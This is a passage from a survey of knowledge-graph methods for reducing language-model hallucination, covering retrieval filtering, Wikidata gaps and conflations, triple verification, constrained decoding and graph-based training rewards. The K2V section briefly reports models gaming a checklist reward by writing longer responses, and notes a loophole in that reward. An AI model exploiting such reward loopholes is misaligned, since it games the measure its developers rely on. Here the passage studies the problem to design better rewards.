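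### Comparison with other methods

The table compares Know³-RAG's exact match scores with the best score among nine other methods, which include direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and several kinds of RAG.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0.235 vs 0.221 | 0.261 vs 0.269 | 0.337 vs 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.270 vs 0.257 | 0.343 vs 0.277 | 0.332 vs 0.299 |
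| GPT-4o-mini | 0.335 vs 0.339 | 0.382 vs 0.383 | 0.396 vs 0.380 |

With the two open models, Know³-RAG clearly led in three of the six comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, it led slightly on PopQA and roughly tied with the best alternative on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its F1 was a little higher than the others' on all three datasets. The best alternative on 2WikiMultiHopQA was GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step without references or a graph.

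That is a modest gain for so much extra work. Each round requires twelve model calls to write the passages, and more to judge their relevance and extract their triples. The comparison also mixes the effect of the graph with the effect of consulting several models. Because the researchers removed only one part at a time, the results don't show how the same six models would perform with a relevance check but no graph.

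Liu and colleagues say that their system significantly reduces hallucinations, but they measured only exact match and F1. These scores show whether the short final answer was right, which concerns hallucination in the first sense, but not whether the filter removed false statements from the references or whether the model's reasoning was sound. The researchers also acknowledge that their simple tools for entity linking and triple extraction add noise, and that graphs are often slow to include new facts.

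### Filtering passages from a search

Other systems use triples to choose among passages that a search has found. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HippoRAG 2, which first has a language model extract triples from every passage in the collection. The system then joins the triples into a graph that also links each passage to the names and phrases it contains. For each question, it finds the five triples whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones.

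The names in the remaining triples become starting points for PageRank, a method that simulates a random walk through the graph. The walk follows links from the starting points and regularly jumps back to them. Passages rank higher the more often the walk visits them. The passages also serve as starting points, and those that resemble the question get more weight.

One test question is which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. An ordinary vector search found the article on Hort, but its next two results were about a park in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and about Hertfordshire. HippoRAG 2 matched the question to the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello), which led it to the article on Montebello, New York.

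Across five datasets, HippoRAG 2 placed an average of 78.2% of the needed passages in its top five, compared with 73.4% for the best vector search. The filter contributed little to this result. On the three datasets with multi-step questions, removing it lowered the average from 87.1% to 86.4%, and on one of them the system did slightly better without it. The average fell much further, to 74.6%, when the system entered the graph by matching names from the question to it instead of matching the whole question to triples.

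*Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that removes redundancy. The system follows links in the graph to collect more passages and weights each link by how similar its passage is to the question. It then keeps only the strongest set of links that connects everything without loops. This discards passages that only repeat a connection, and the system uses the remaining links to arrange the passages for the model.

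Such filters have no triples to use for a passage if extraction fails. *Multimodal CoLRAG-TF* (2026) used a small Qwen model to extract triples from 2,403 blocks of text about disasters. Extraction failed on 14% of the blocks, and the system skipped them, so no triples pointed to them.

None of these three systems checks whether a passage is true, since their graphs come from the passages themselves.

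### Settling conflicts between sources

Triples can still reveal where sources disagree, but the system then needs a way to choose between them. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) leaves the choice to a language model, which reads the source passages and keeps the triple it judges more accurate. If the triples seem equally valid, the prompt tells the model to prefer the more specific or credible source. The model may also report that it can't resolve the conflict.

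*MultiRAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a score for each value. One part of the score measures how well the value agrees with those from other sources. The other combines a language model's rating of the value's authority with the source's record on earlier questions. The system discards values that score too low. When asked about flight CA981 from Beijing to New York, it scored the airline's data 0.89 and a user forum 0.47. It rejected a report that the flight was on time and answered that a typhoon had delayed it until after 14:30.

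Wu and colleagues tested MultiRAG on data about films, books, flights and stocks, with up to 20 sources for each subject. This table shows its F1 with and without the scoring:

| Data | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Books | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Flights | 74.9 | 52.1 |
| Stocks | 78.6 | 45.4 |

There were only 100 questions for each kind of data, but drops of 20 to 33 points are too large to be due to chance. The benefit is much greater than that of Know³-RAG's triple check, probably because these sources often give competing values for the same thing, which the system can compare directly.

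Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. The researchers added copies of the triples with their relations shuffled, in an amount equal to 70% of the original data, and F1 on films fell only from 54.8 to 49.9. But shuffling produces random errors, which seldom agree. If ten websites copy the same wrong departure time, the agreement score will favour it.

A passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, look for such conflicts by measuring how uncertain the model is. Their system turns the retrieved passages into triples and joins these into short paths. It then has the model answer the question once from memory and once with each path, and compares the entropy of the answers. For options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

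*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … )

The system averages this over the words or word pieces in the answer. If the model gives one option all the probability, *H* is 0. If it splits the probability evenly among four, *H* is 2. TruthfulRAG keeps a path only if it raises the entropy by more than a threshold, which is 1 for GPT-4o-mini. It would keep a path that raised *H* from 0 to 2. The researchers reason that evidence that raises the entropy probably contradicts what the model learned in training, and they want the model to follow the evidence. However, an irrelevant path could raise the entropy too.

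The researchers tested the graph and the entropy filter separately. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, averaged over four datasets.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.6 |
| Entropy filter without the graph | 76.4 |
| Graph without the entropy filter | 77.4 |
| Both | 78.8 |

Either part alone provides most of the improvement, and adding the graph to the filter gains only 2.4 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system took 35 to 45 seconds per question, compared with less than a second for ordinary RAG.

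These scores mostly measure whether the model followed the passages, which concerns hallucination in the second sense. In one test question, the supplied passage placed the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo in the state of Sinaloa. The path containing this claim raised the model's entropy, so TruthfulRAG kept it, and the model answered "Sinaloa". The test marked this answer correct, but Nuevo Laredo is in Tamaulipas. TruthfulRAG could not detect the error because it built its graph from the passage.

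## What can a graph say about facts it lacks or has wrong?

Unlike TruthfulRAG's graph, Wikidata and DBpedia don't come from the passage the model is reading, but they have their own gaps and errors. A checker has nothing to compare a claim against when the graph lacks the relevant fact, and it may reject a true claim when the graph has the fact wrong.

### Where the gaps are

Many Wikidata entries contain only a few facts. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on these gaps, notes that few editors work across the whole graph and most keep to a handful of topics. This makes Wikidata's coverage very uneven.

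In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) compared entries for writers and oil paintings. They scored each entry on six features, including how specific its facts are and how many qualifiers, references and incoming links it has. A clustering program then grouped the entries, from thin "stubs" to rich ones.

| Group | Entries | Stubs | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian writers, women | 426 | 66% | 1% |
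| Nigerian writers, men | 1,396 | 80% | 1% |
| UK writers, women | 4,649 | 33% | 15% |
| UK writers, men | 7,996 | 32% | 24% |
| Brazilian oil paintings | 852 | 48% | 13% |
| French oil paintings | 901 | 0% | 20% |

These rates don't measure how often facts are missing, since a stub may still give a writer's date of birth. But the stubs for writers have almost no qualifiers, so a checker often couldn't use them to tell when a writer held a job.

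Gaps in particular relations are harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that ought to be there. A tool called Recoin instead estimates completeness by comparing an entry with similar ones. It finds the five relations most common in similar entries that the entry lacks, and subtracts their average frequency from 100%. If 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of similar writers have the five missing relations, the average is 70% and the entry gets a completeness score of 30%. Recoin largely misses gaps shared by the whole group. If hardly any Nigerian writer's entry lists a school, a missing school barely lowers an entry's score.

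The hierarchy of classes, which a program needs to work out that a violinist is a musician, is more complete. *A Multi-Axial Mindset* counts 4,239,608 classes in Wikidata, of which 28,648 (0.7%) have no chain of "subclass of" links to the most general class.

Some kinds of claim rarely appear as triples. A graph can record a person's cause of death, but it rarely records that one event caused another, as in "the strike ended because the company raised wages." It can record an opinion only indirectly, for example as the score a critic gave a film, and that doesn't settle whether the film is good. Events in progress are hard to keep current because somebody has to enter each change, and the number of people missing after an earthquake may change several times a day.

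### The ceiling that coverage sets

If a graph covers 40% of the false claims in a model's answers and the checker catches 90% of those, the checker catches 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of all the false claims. With the same graph, a perfect checker would catch only 40%. If the graph covered 60%, the original checker would catch 54%.

Coverage is likely to be lower for false claims than for true ones, since contradicting a claim requires a rule as well as a triple. It is also likely to be lowest where models make the most mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about famous subjects and 1,000 about obscure ones. The graph covers 70% of the claims about famous subjects, and 5% of them are false. It covers 20% of the claims about obscure subjects, and 25% of them are false. Average coverage is 45%, but 250 of the 300 false claims are about obscure subjects, so the graph covers only 85 of the 300,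 or 28%.

Treating every missing triple as false seems to remove the ceiling. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, the graph covers 40% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, and the checker never rejects a true claim that the graph covers.

| | Missing means unknown | Missing means false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, out of 100 | 36 | 96 |
| True claims rejected, out of 900 | 0 | 540 |
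| Share of rejections that are right | 100% | 15% |

The checker now rejects nearly all false claims, but also 60% of true ones. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers safer grounds for rejecting a claim, such as an explicit negative fact or an editor's statement that a list is complete.

### Which missing facts do the most harm

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph, removed up to about 30% of the triples in four ways, and measured how much the F1 of 13 systems fell.

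| Triples removed | Loss of F1 points, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Near the answer | 10.3 to 21.3 |
| At random | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| Those with the most common relations | −5.2 to 11.2 |
| Around the entity in the question | −24.1 to 4.2 |

A negative loss means the system improved. Five of the 13 systems did better without some of the facts around the question's entity, and one older system, NSM, rose from 46.7 to 70.8, probably because irrelevant facts interfere.

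The large losses from removing triples near the answer result partly from the test's design. Removing every triple that mentions the answer also removes its name from the prompt, so a model would have to supply it from memory. The losses were greatest when little other information could help. For four language models given the triples directly, the average loss was 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest. It was 30.2 points for questions with several answers and 14.4 for those with one.

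Average coverage is therefore a poor predictor of how well a graph will work. Checking a claim about a person requires the particular triple that bears on it, however many other facts about that person the graph contains.

### Abstain, predict, remember or search

Suppose a user asks who the Prince of Wales's wife is, and the graph lists Prince William as the holder of the title but has no triple for his spouse. A system can abstain and report that the graph lacks the answer. It can instead predict the missing link from patterns in the rest of the graph, have a language model supply the name from its training, or search for a passage that gives it.

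*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes XoG, a system that predicts missing links. It splits the question into who holds the title and whom he married. It lists the relations in William's entry and adds others common for entities of the same type, so "spouse" is an option even if his entry lacks it. A ComplEx embedding then ranks the entities that could complete the triple, and a language model chooses among them.

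The researchers tested XoG on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions based on Freebase, after removing 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers. CWQ's questions tend to need more steps. ToG is an older system that only follows links already in the graph. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers on WebQSP, then on CWQ.

| Model | No graph | ToG, damaged graph | XoG, damaged graph | XoG, full graph |
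|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 / 54.1 | 63.4 / 37.9 | 77.6 / 55.7 | 83.7 / 64.4 |
| GPT-4 | 76.4 / 55.5 | 71.8 / 56.1 | 83.5 / 64.7 | 85.7 / 72.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 / 74.0 | 78.6 / 74.1 | 83.8 / 75.9 | 87.3 / 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 / 62.8 | 78.6 / 68.2 | 85.4 / 68.8 | 89.2 / 77.6 |

On WebQSP, all four models did worse using ToG with a damaged graph than using no graph. XoG always beat the model alone, but sometimes by less than two points. El Khatib and Difallah write that unaided models fall "well below" XoG even when the graph is damaged, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's scores of 76.0 alone and 77.6 with XoG.

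Without link prediction, GPT-3.5's score on the damaged WebQSP graph fell from 77.6 to 62.0. XoG also scored about 11 points higher with GPT-3.5, and 3 to 4 points higher with GPT-4, than GoG, a system that has the language model fill gaps with facts it learned in training. The comparison doesn't include GoG with the newer models, which have learned more facts.

On BRINK, a test based on Wikidata, XoG's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when the graph was incomplete. The next best system without special training scored 0.40, and the best system with such training scored 0.68. In all these tests, researchers made the gaps deliberately. Real gaps are more common around obscure entities, as El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge, and an embedding has fewer facts to learn from there.

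A predicted link can help answer a question, but it is weak evidence for checking an answer. It shows that a triple resembles others in the graph, and a language model's false statements often resemble them too.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, compared GoG, which adds links from the model's memory, with their own system, TGComplete, which adds a link only if it finds a supporting passage and otherwise abstains. They removed triples from graphs for WebQSP and CWQ. Because they knew which triples were gone, they could check separately whether an added link was correct and whether any text supported it.

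Between 76% and 96% of the correct links had no supporting passage, even after a search of all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in the collection. The researchers call this the provenance gap. For example, the collection had no support for the triple (English, spoken in, Cyprus). The two names appeared together only because of a mention of "James II of Cyprus".

The figure would probably be lower if the search had counted evidence spread over two articles or found on the wider web, rather than requiring a single article to support the whole link. Still, it is a serious warning against treating missing textual support as a sign of error. A fact's absence from text, like its absence from a graph, proves little.

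The table compares the two systems with 40% of the relevant triples removed and Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. A link counts as matching only if it is identical to a removed triple, so some links that don't match may also be true.

| | GoG, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | GoG, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Match a removed triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
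| Have strict support in a passage | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Exact match of final answers | 39.3 | 38.3 | 64.0 | 68.3 |

Requiring text made the added links more reliable, but 24% of the links that TGComplete rejected on CWQ and 50% of those it rejected on WebQSP were correct. The differences in final answers could be due to chance, since each test had only 300 questions.

The final answers changed so little because few relied on the added links. At least 95% of GoG's correct answers didn't need an unsupported link. Usually the remaining triples already led to the answer, and on CWQ the model produced 30.5% of its correct answers without any path through the graph. A system can therefore score well while adding many false links, which matters if it stores them or shows them to users as evidence.

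Abstaining is the safest default for a fact checker, and a text search is worthwhile if the claim is important enough. Prediction and memory are better for suggesting what to search for.

### Wrong, outdated and merged entries

Wrong triples can do more damage than missing ones, and as models improve, they cause a larger share of the checker's flags. Suppose again that the graph covers 40% of claims and the checker catches 90% of the false ones it covers, but now 2% of the triples are wrong and lead the checker to reject true claims. If 100 out of 1,000 claims are false, the checker correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags about 7. If only 10 are false, it correctly flags about 4 and wrongly flags about 8. In the second case, a system that corrected answers automatically would add more errors than it removed.

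Some errors come from how a graph divides people into entries. *Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2023) distinguishes conflations, where one entry mixes several entities, from duplications, where several entries describe the same one. A duplicate splits a person's facts, so a checker that reaches one entry may miss what is in the other. A conflation is worse because it can support false claims. If Wikidata had a single entry for both Clara Holms, it would support a false biography of a swimmer who discovered a dye and died at eleven, and even D-FActScore would give that biography a perfect score.

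People and programs both create these errors. Someone importing a database may match a record to the wrong person of the same name, which is easy to do when both are geologists who taught at the same university in the same period. A program may also copy facts from a library record that already mixes two people. Programs that edit on their own need the community's approval for each task, but people who upload large batches with semi-automatic tools don't.

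Wikidata editors look for entries that conflate different people by searching for people with two dates or places of birth. This produces false alarms, because "1933" and "1 March 1933" can both be right, as can Brooklyn and New York. Editors can also look for entries with two identifiers from the same outside catalogue, or for two entries that share an identifier. In August 2023, there were 70,566 such problems (about 2.2%) among the 3.2 million entries with an identifier from VIAF, a catalogue of authors used by libraries. For ORCID, which identifies researchers, the rate was about 0.15%. In each case, either Wikidata or the outside catalogue could be wrong.

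Nobody knows how many conflated entries there are. Duplicates are easier to count once editors have found them, and by September 2023 editors had merged about 4.1 million entries into others. Merging takes seconds, but to split a conflated entry, an editor has to decide by hand which person each fact belongs to.

Other triples were once right but are now out of date. Qualifiers can give the dates, but *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) cites an estimate that over a million Wikidata statements lack a qualifier they should have. Systems that try to fill gaps also do poorly on recent facts. On 200 questions that needed up-to-date knowledge, GoG answered 13.5% correctly and TGComplete 14.5%.

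### Checking the graph's own facts

References would make errors easier to find, but many statements have none. Adam and Kliegr found 53 statements in Wikidata's entry for Václav Havel, the former Czech president, that lacked a required reference. They built a system that searches for a source and has a language model decide whether a passage directly supports the triple.

They tested the model's part of this on 1,719 true biomedical triples and an equal number of false ones, made by swapping in a different object. Llama 3 70B had a precision of 88% and a recall of 44%, so it was usually right when it confirmed a triple but failed to confirm more than half of the true ones. This makes it useful for finding references but much less useful for finding errors. At the same rates, it would leave about 564 triples unconfirmed in a graph with 980 true triples and 20 false ones, and only 19 of the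 unconfirmed triples would be false.

Newer systems search repeatedly. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, which plans its search using the definition of the relation and 200 worked examples, then consults nearby triples, Wikipedia and the web. It judged 87.1% of triples correctly on a test from Freebase and 93.6% on one from Wikidata. The researchers had again made half of the triples in each test false by swapping in another entity of the same type.

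Real errors seem to be much harder to detect than made-up ones. *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn a triple into search queries, rewrite them if they fail, and stop once it has enough evidence. The training rewarded correct verdicts and penalised every search after the first, which cut the average number of searches from 3.24 to 1.63 without lowering accuracy. The average of the model's F1 scores for true and false triples was 0.871 on made-up errors involving rare relations, but 0.608 on 451 triples from a Korean company's graph, where the errors were real.

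Even 0.608 probably overstates how well AgentKGV would do in practice, because the company's graph is closer to what a checker would face. That graph had 114 false triples out of 451, and AgentKGV's F1 for finding them was 0.422. Flagging every triple as false would have scored 0.40. The two tests also differed in language, subject and search tool, so the type of error may not explain the whole drop.

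These methods use language models to check graphs that may later be used to check language models. This is circular if both steps rely on the same source. For example, AgentKGV skips the search when the model is confident in its answer. If the model approves a false triple from memory, and the graph later "confirms" the same false claim in that model's answer, the match is not independent evidence for the claim.

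Adam and Kliegr tried to prevent this by having the model judge only the passage it was given, but this doesn't always work. In one of their examples, GPT-4 judged that a passage showed that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, although it wrote in its explanation that the passage didn't mention phosphorescence.

The text used to check a graph's facts must also be independent of the graph's source. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, so comparing them with the same Wikipedia article can reveal a copying error but not a mistake in the article. Adam and Kliegr exclude Wikipedia from their web search, and another version of their system follows an article's references to the original sources.

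Without outside evidence from Wikipedia and the web, SHARP's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on the Freebase test and 13.1 on the Wikidata test. But when Ma and colleagues read the evidence behind 100 of its correct verdicts, they found that it supported only 84 of them. They recommend that SHARP abstain when the evidence is weak or conflicting, and that a person review the triple before anyone changes the graph.

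## Can a graph guide a model while it writes or is trained?

A graph can also guide a model before there is a draft to check, either by restricting the model's words as it writes or by supplying examples and rewards that developers use to train it. Gaps and errors in the graph then affect the draft itself.

### Allowing only paths that exist

In constrained decoding, a program lets a model choose only words that fit a rule. GENRE, the entity linker, used a prefix tree of article titles for this. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fill the tree with paths through a knowledge graph instead. Their method, graph-constrained reasoning, works as follows:

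1. The system finds the entities in the question and collects the paths that start from them, up to a set number of links.
2. It writes each path out as text and stores the texts in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch.
3. A language model writes a path. At each step, the program looks up which word pieces continue a stored path and sets the probability of all others to zero.
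4. A second, general-purpose model reads several of these paths and answers the question.

Suppose the question is "In which country was Marie Curie born?" and a toy graph contains three two-link paths from her entry:

| First link | Second link |
|---|---|
| place of birth → Warsaw | country → Poland |
| place of death → Passy | country → France |
| spouse → Pierre Curie | place of birth → Paris |

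After "Marie Curie", the model gives "place of birth" a probability of 0.5, "nationality" 0.3, and "place of death" and "spouse" 0.1 each. No stored path continues with "nationality", so the program removes it and divides the others by their sum, 0.7. "Place of birth" rises to 0.71, and the model picks it. The model would now prefer "Paris" (0.6) to "Warsaw" (0.3), but only "Warsaw" continues a stored path, so its probability rises to 1. The path then has to end with "country" and "Poland". If *A* is the set of words that continue a stored path, the new probability of a word *w* is

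*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) / (sum of *p*(*v*) over all *v* in *A*) if *w* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

This guarantees that the path exists in the graph. The program allows only words that keep the text matching the beginning of at least one stored path, and it lets the model stop only where a stored path ends.

The argument uses only the starting entity from the question. If the model picks "place of death" at the first step, the tree leads it by two true links to France, which is the wrong answer. A similar error occurred on a real test question about which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. The model followed real links from Bligh to Queensland, the state she had led as premier, but her seat was South Brisbane.

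The rescaling also hides how uncertain the model was. The probability of "Warsaw" would have risen to 1 even if the model had originally given it 0.001. If the graph had no birthplace for Curie, the model would have had to write one of the other two paths, unless the designers had given it a way to decline.

Training affects the results far more than the guarantee does. With the same constraint, the hit rate on WebQSP (the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer) was 28% for a model without special training and 93% after fine-tuning. Both versions could write only real paths, but the fine-tuned one had learned which path suits which question. Luo and colleagues also report that 100% of the paths were faithful to the graph. The constraint guarantees this, and they calculated the figure only for questions the system answered correctly, so it doesn't show how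 often a real path leads to a wrong answer.

The trained model can work with graphs it has never seen, since a new graph only requires a new tree. But the paths can't contain a fact that is missing from the graph in use. The tree also grows quickly as paths get longer. If every entity had 50 links, each starting point would have 2,500 two-link paths and 125,000 three-link paths. Work on such constraints continues. *Faico* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines graph search with constraints from the schema, the rules on which kinds of entity a relation can join.

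### Building a graph while answering

A system can build a small graph for each question instead of depending on an existing one. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model write triples from memory and then correct them by searching. In one example, the model has to name the play that was the original basis for Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*, which Dag Achatz transcribed for piano.

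The model starts with the entities in the question and the relations between them. It then adds triples from memory, such as (Symphonic Dances, is from, West Side Story), moving up to three links away from the question. It picks doubtful or incomplete triples, searches Wikipedia and Google for each, and corrects or extends the graph. It can repeat this step up to five times. In this example, the search adds (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet). Finally, the model answers "Romeo and Juliet" from the finished graph.

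The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge accepted when Llama 4 Scout was the underlying model. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4.

| Method | CWQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 |
| Graph from memory | 68.1 | 48.3 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| Graph corrected by search | 68.7 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

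Without outside evidence, writing triples from memory scores two to four points higher than ordinary reasoning. The larger gain, from 14.1 to 37.1 on SimpleQA, comes from the search. Wu and colleagues credit the graph with making the search more precise, since each query targets one triple. That is plausible, but their RAG baseline searched only Wikipedia, while their system also used Google. They did not test Google search without a graph, so much of the 20-point lead over RAG could come from the better search engine.

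Better evidence doesn't always produce better answers. On SimpleQA, the search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.9% to 43.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 25.3% to 23.5%, even though the share of needed facts in its graphs rose from 22.6% to 49.4%. Gemini evidently failed to use many of the facts it had found. Wu and colleagues also found that questions needing more steps produced larger graphs and less accurate answers.

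These scores measure hallucination in the first sense only indirectly. SimpleQA's scoring separates wrong answers from refusals, but the researchers report only the share of correct answers, so a system that replaced wrong answers with refusals would show no improvement.

### Imitating reasoning that follows the graph

Developers can also use a graph to write training examples. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, took about 3,500 questions from CWQ and found the shortest Wikidata paths from the entities in each question to its correct answer. They gave the questions and paths to two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the 3,886 reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. They then trained eight models, with 360 million to 32 billion parameters, to reproduce these traces word by word.

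For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on 3,434 traces that the two reasoning models had written without any paths. This comparison isolates the effect of the graph, but the headline result uses the untrained model as its baseline. On six test sets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on graph traces scored 6 to 14 points higher than the untrained version at pass@16, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right.

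Pass@16 is a generous measure, since a model with an independent 10% chance of being right on each attempt would score 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Someone using the model would still have to work out which of the 16 answers to believe, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an upper bound. The table shows the same model's accuracy, in percent, when it answers once.

| Test set | Before training | Plain traces | Graph traces |
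|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| ExaQT | 36.2 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| GrailQA | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| SimpleQA | 8.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Mintaka | 67.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| WebQSP | 62.1 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Training on graph traces produced a sizeable gain only on CWQ, which supplied the training questions, and plain traces produced nearly as large a gain there. Graph traces lowered accuracy on WebQSP and changed it by a point or less on the other four test sets. Across all eight models and six test sets, graph traces beat plain traces in only 15 of 48 comparisons. Six of those were with the smallest Qwen model, which improved on every test. Its accuracy on CWQ rose from 13.5% to 20.9% with graph traces and to 19.0% with plain traces.

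So there is little sign that the benefit extends to facts outside the training paths. The researchers do find that, with 16 attempts, graph traces help most on SimpleQA questions that need three or more links. But they also put questions with no recorded relations in that group, assuming these need more than three links, so the group may contain easier questions.

A model can also do well in this kind of training without learning to be accurate. The teachers wrote their traces with the path as input, but the student gets only the question. Training rewards the student for stating a fact as firmly as its teacher did, even if it hasn't learned the fact. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the graph traces give more definite answers. They also checked only each trace's final answer, so traces with an earlier false step could stay in the training set.

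### Rewards for filling in blanks

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but answers in medicine or law are rarely so easy to check. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, use a graph to produce questions in such fields with answers that a program can check.

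The K2V system has a large Qwen model build a graph from 20 to 40 megabytes of text on agriculture, law or medicine. It picks three entities joined by two relations, hides one entity, and has the model write the rest as a fill-in-the-blank question. One question describes a nerve disease, the chromosome where the responsible gene lies and what the gene's protein does, and leaves a blank for the gene's name, TRPV4.

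For each attempt, the model can get up to 0.75 for using the right format and 6 for the right answer. A small judge model also compares the reasoning with a checklist, and the third reward is the share of items the reasoning meets. K2V gives this third reward only if the answer is right. With full marks for format, a correct answer whose reasoning meets five of seven items earns 0.75 + 6 + 0.71 = 7.46, while a wrong answer earns 0.75 even if its reasoning looks perfect.

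The researchers showed why this condition is needed by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the reward missing. The table gives its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and SeedBench, which covers seed science.

| Reward | MedQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| All three, checklist only if the answer is right | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| All three, checklist always | 72.2 | 53.4 |
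| No checklist | 75.9 | 61.6 |
| No reward for the answer | 66.9 | 43.5 |

Without a reward for the answer, the model's responses grew longer, because longer texts meet more items on the checklist. After about 500 training steps, the computers ran out of memory. When there was a reward for the answer but the checklist reward didn't depend on it, the model again wrote long responses, which scored well on the checklist and poorly on the answers.

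Even the full reward has a small loophole. The checklist for the TRPV4 question tests whether the reasoning states the gene's chromosome, the protein's role and the effects of mutations, but the question already gives all of these. A model that knows the gene's name could meet all five factual items by repeating the question with the blank filled in. The checklist then measures thoroughness more than reasoning. This probably does little harm, since a right answer is worth at least six times as much.

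The next table compares average accuracy in each field for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. SDR and BDS are other ways of making training questions from the same texts. SDR doesn't use a graph, while BDS turns graph paths into multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Agriculture | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 69.1 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
| SDR | 74.9 | 65.5 | 79.5 |
| BDS | 72.1 | 62.9 | 75.0 |
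| K2V | 78.1 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

The chat model had no training on these texts, so SDR is the fairer comparison, and K2V scores 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than SDR. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the graph. BDS also uses a graph, yet it does worse than SDR in all three fields. When the 3-billion-parameter model was only trained to imitate K2V's questions and answers, it scored just 54.1% on MedQA, so the graph's facts are not enough without the reinforcement learning. K2V also failed badly on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 22.7% in medicine after training. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to reinforcement learning.

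This is better evidence of transfer than *Follow the Path* provides, because the exam questions don't come from the graph. The researchers searched for sequences of 22 word pieces shared between training and test questions, and found them in 5 of 1,975 SeedBench questions, 30 of 9,500 in the law test and none of the 3,426 in MedQA. That rules out copied wording on any large scale, but the same facts could still appear in different words, and a medical encyclopedia will contain many facts that medical exams ask about. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new questions, but not necessarily to new facts.

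The model also learns to agree with the texts, whether they are right or wrong. Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations from the graph with the passages they came from, and found that 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations matched. But if a web page on rice farming contained an error, the error would still match its passage when copied into the graph, and the training would reward the model for repeating it.

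### Pushing down the popular wrong answer

Language models often give a well-known but wrong answer to a question about something obscure. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unbalanced training text. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. The right answer can still be in the model's weights. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of, "Yungay Province" ranked 29th among its 50 most likely answers.

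PretrainRL works on base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions. For each kind of question, such as who composed a film's music, it collects the 20 answers that the model gives most often. It then pairs the correct answer from Wikidata with five wrong ones from that list, and trains the model to prefer the correct one by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the model tries to minimise

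loss = −log σ(β × [log(*r*′/*r*) − log(*w*′/*w*)])

where *r* and *w* are the probabilities of the right and wrong answers before training, *r*′ and *w*′ are the current ones, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and β is a constant, here 0.1.

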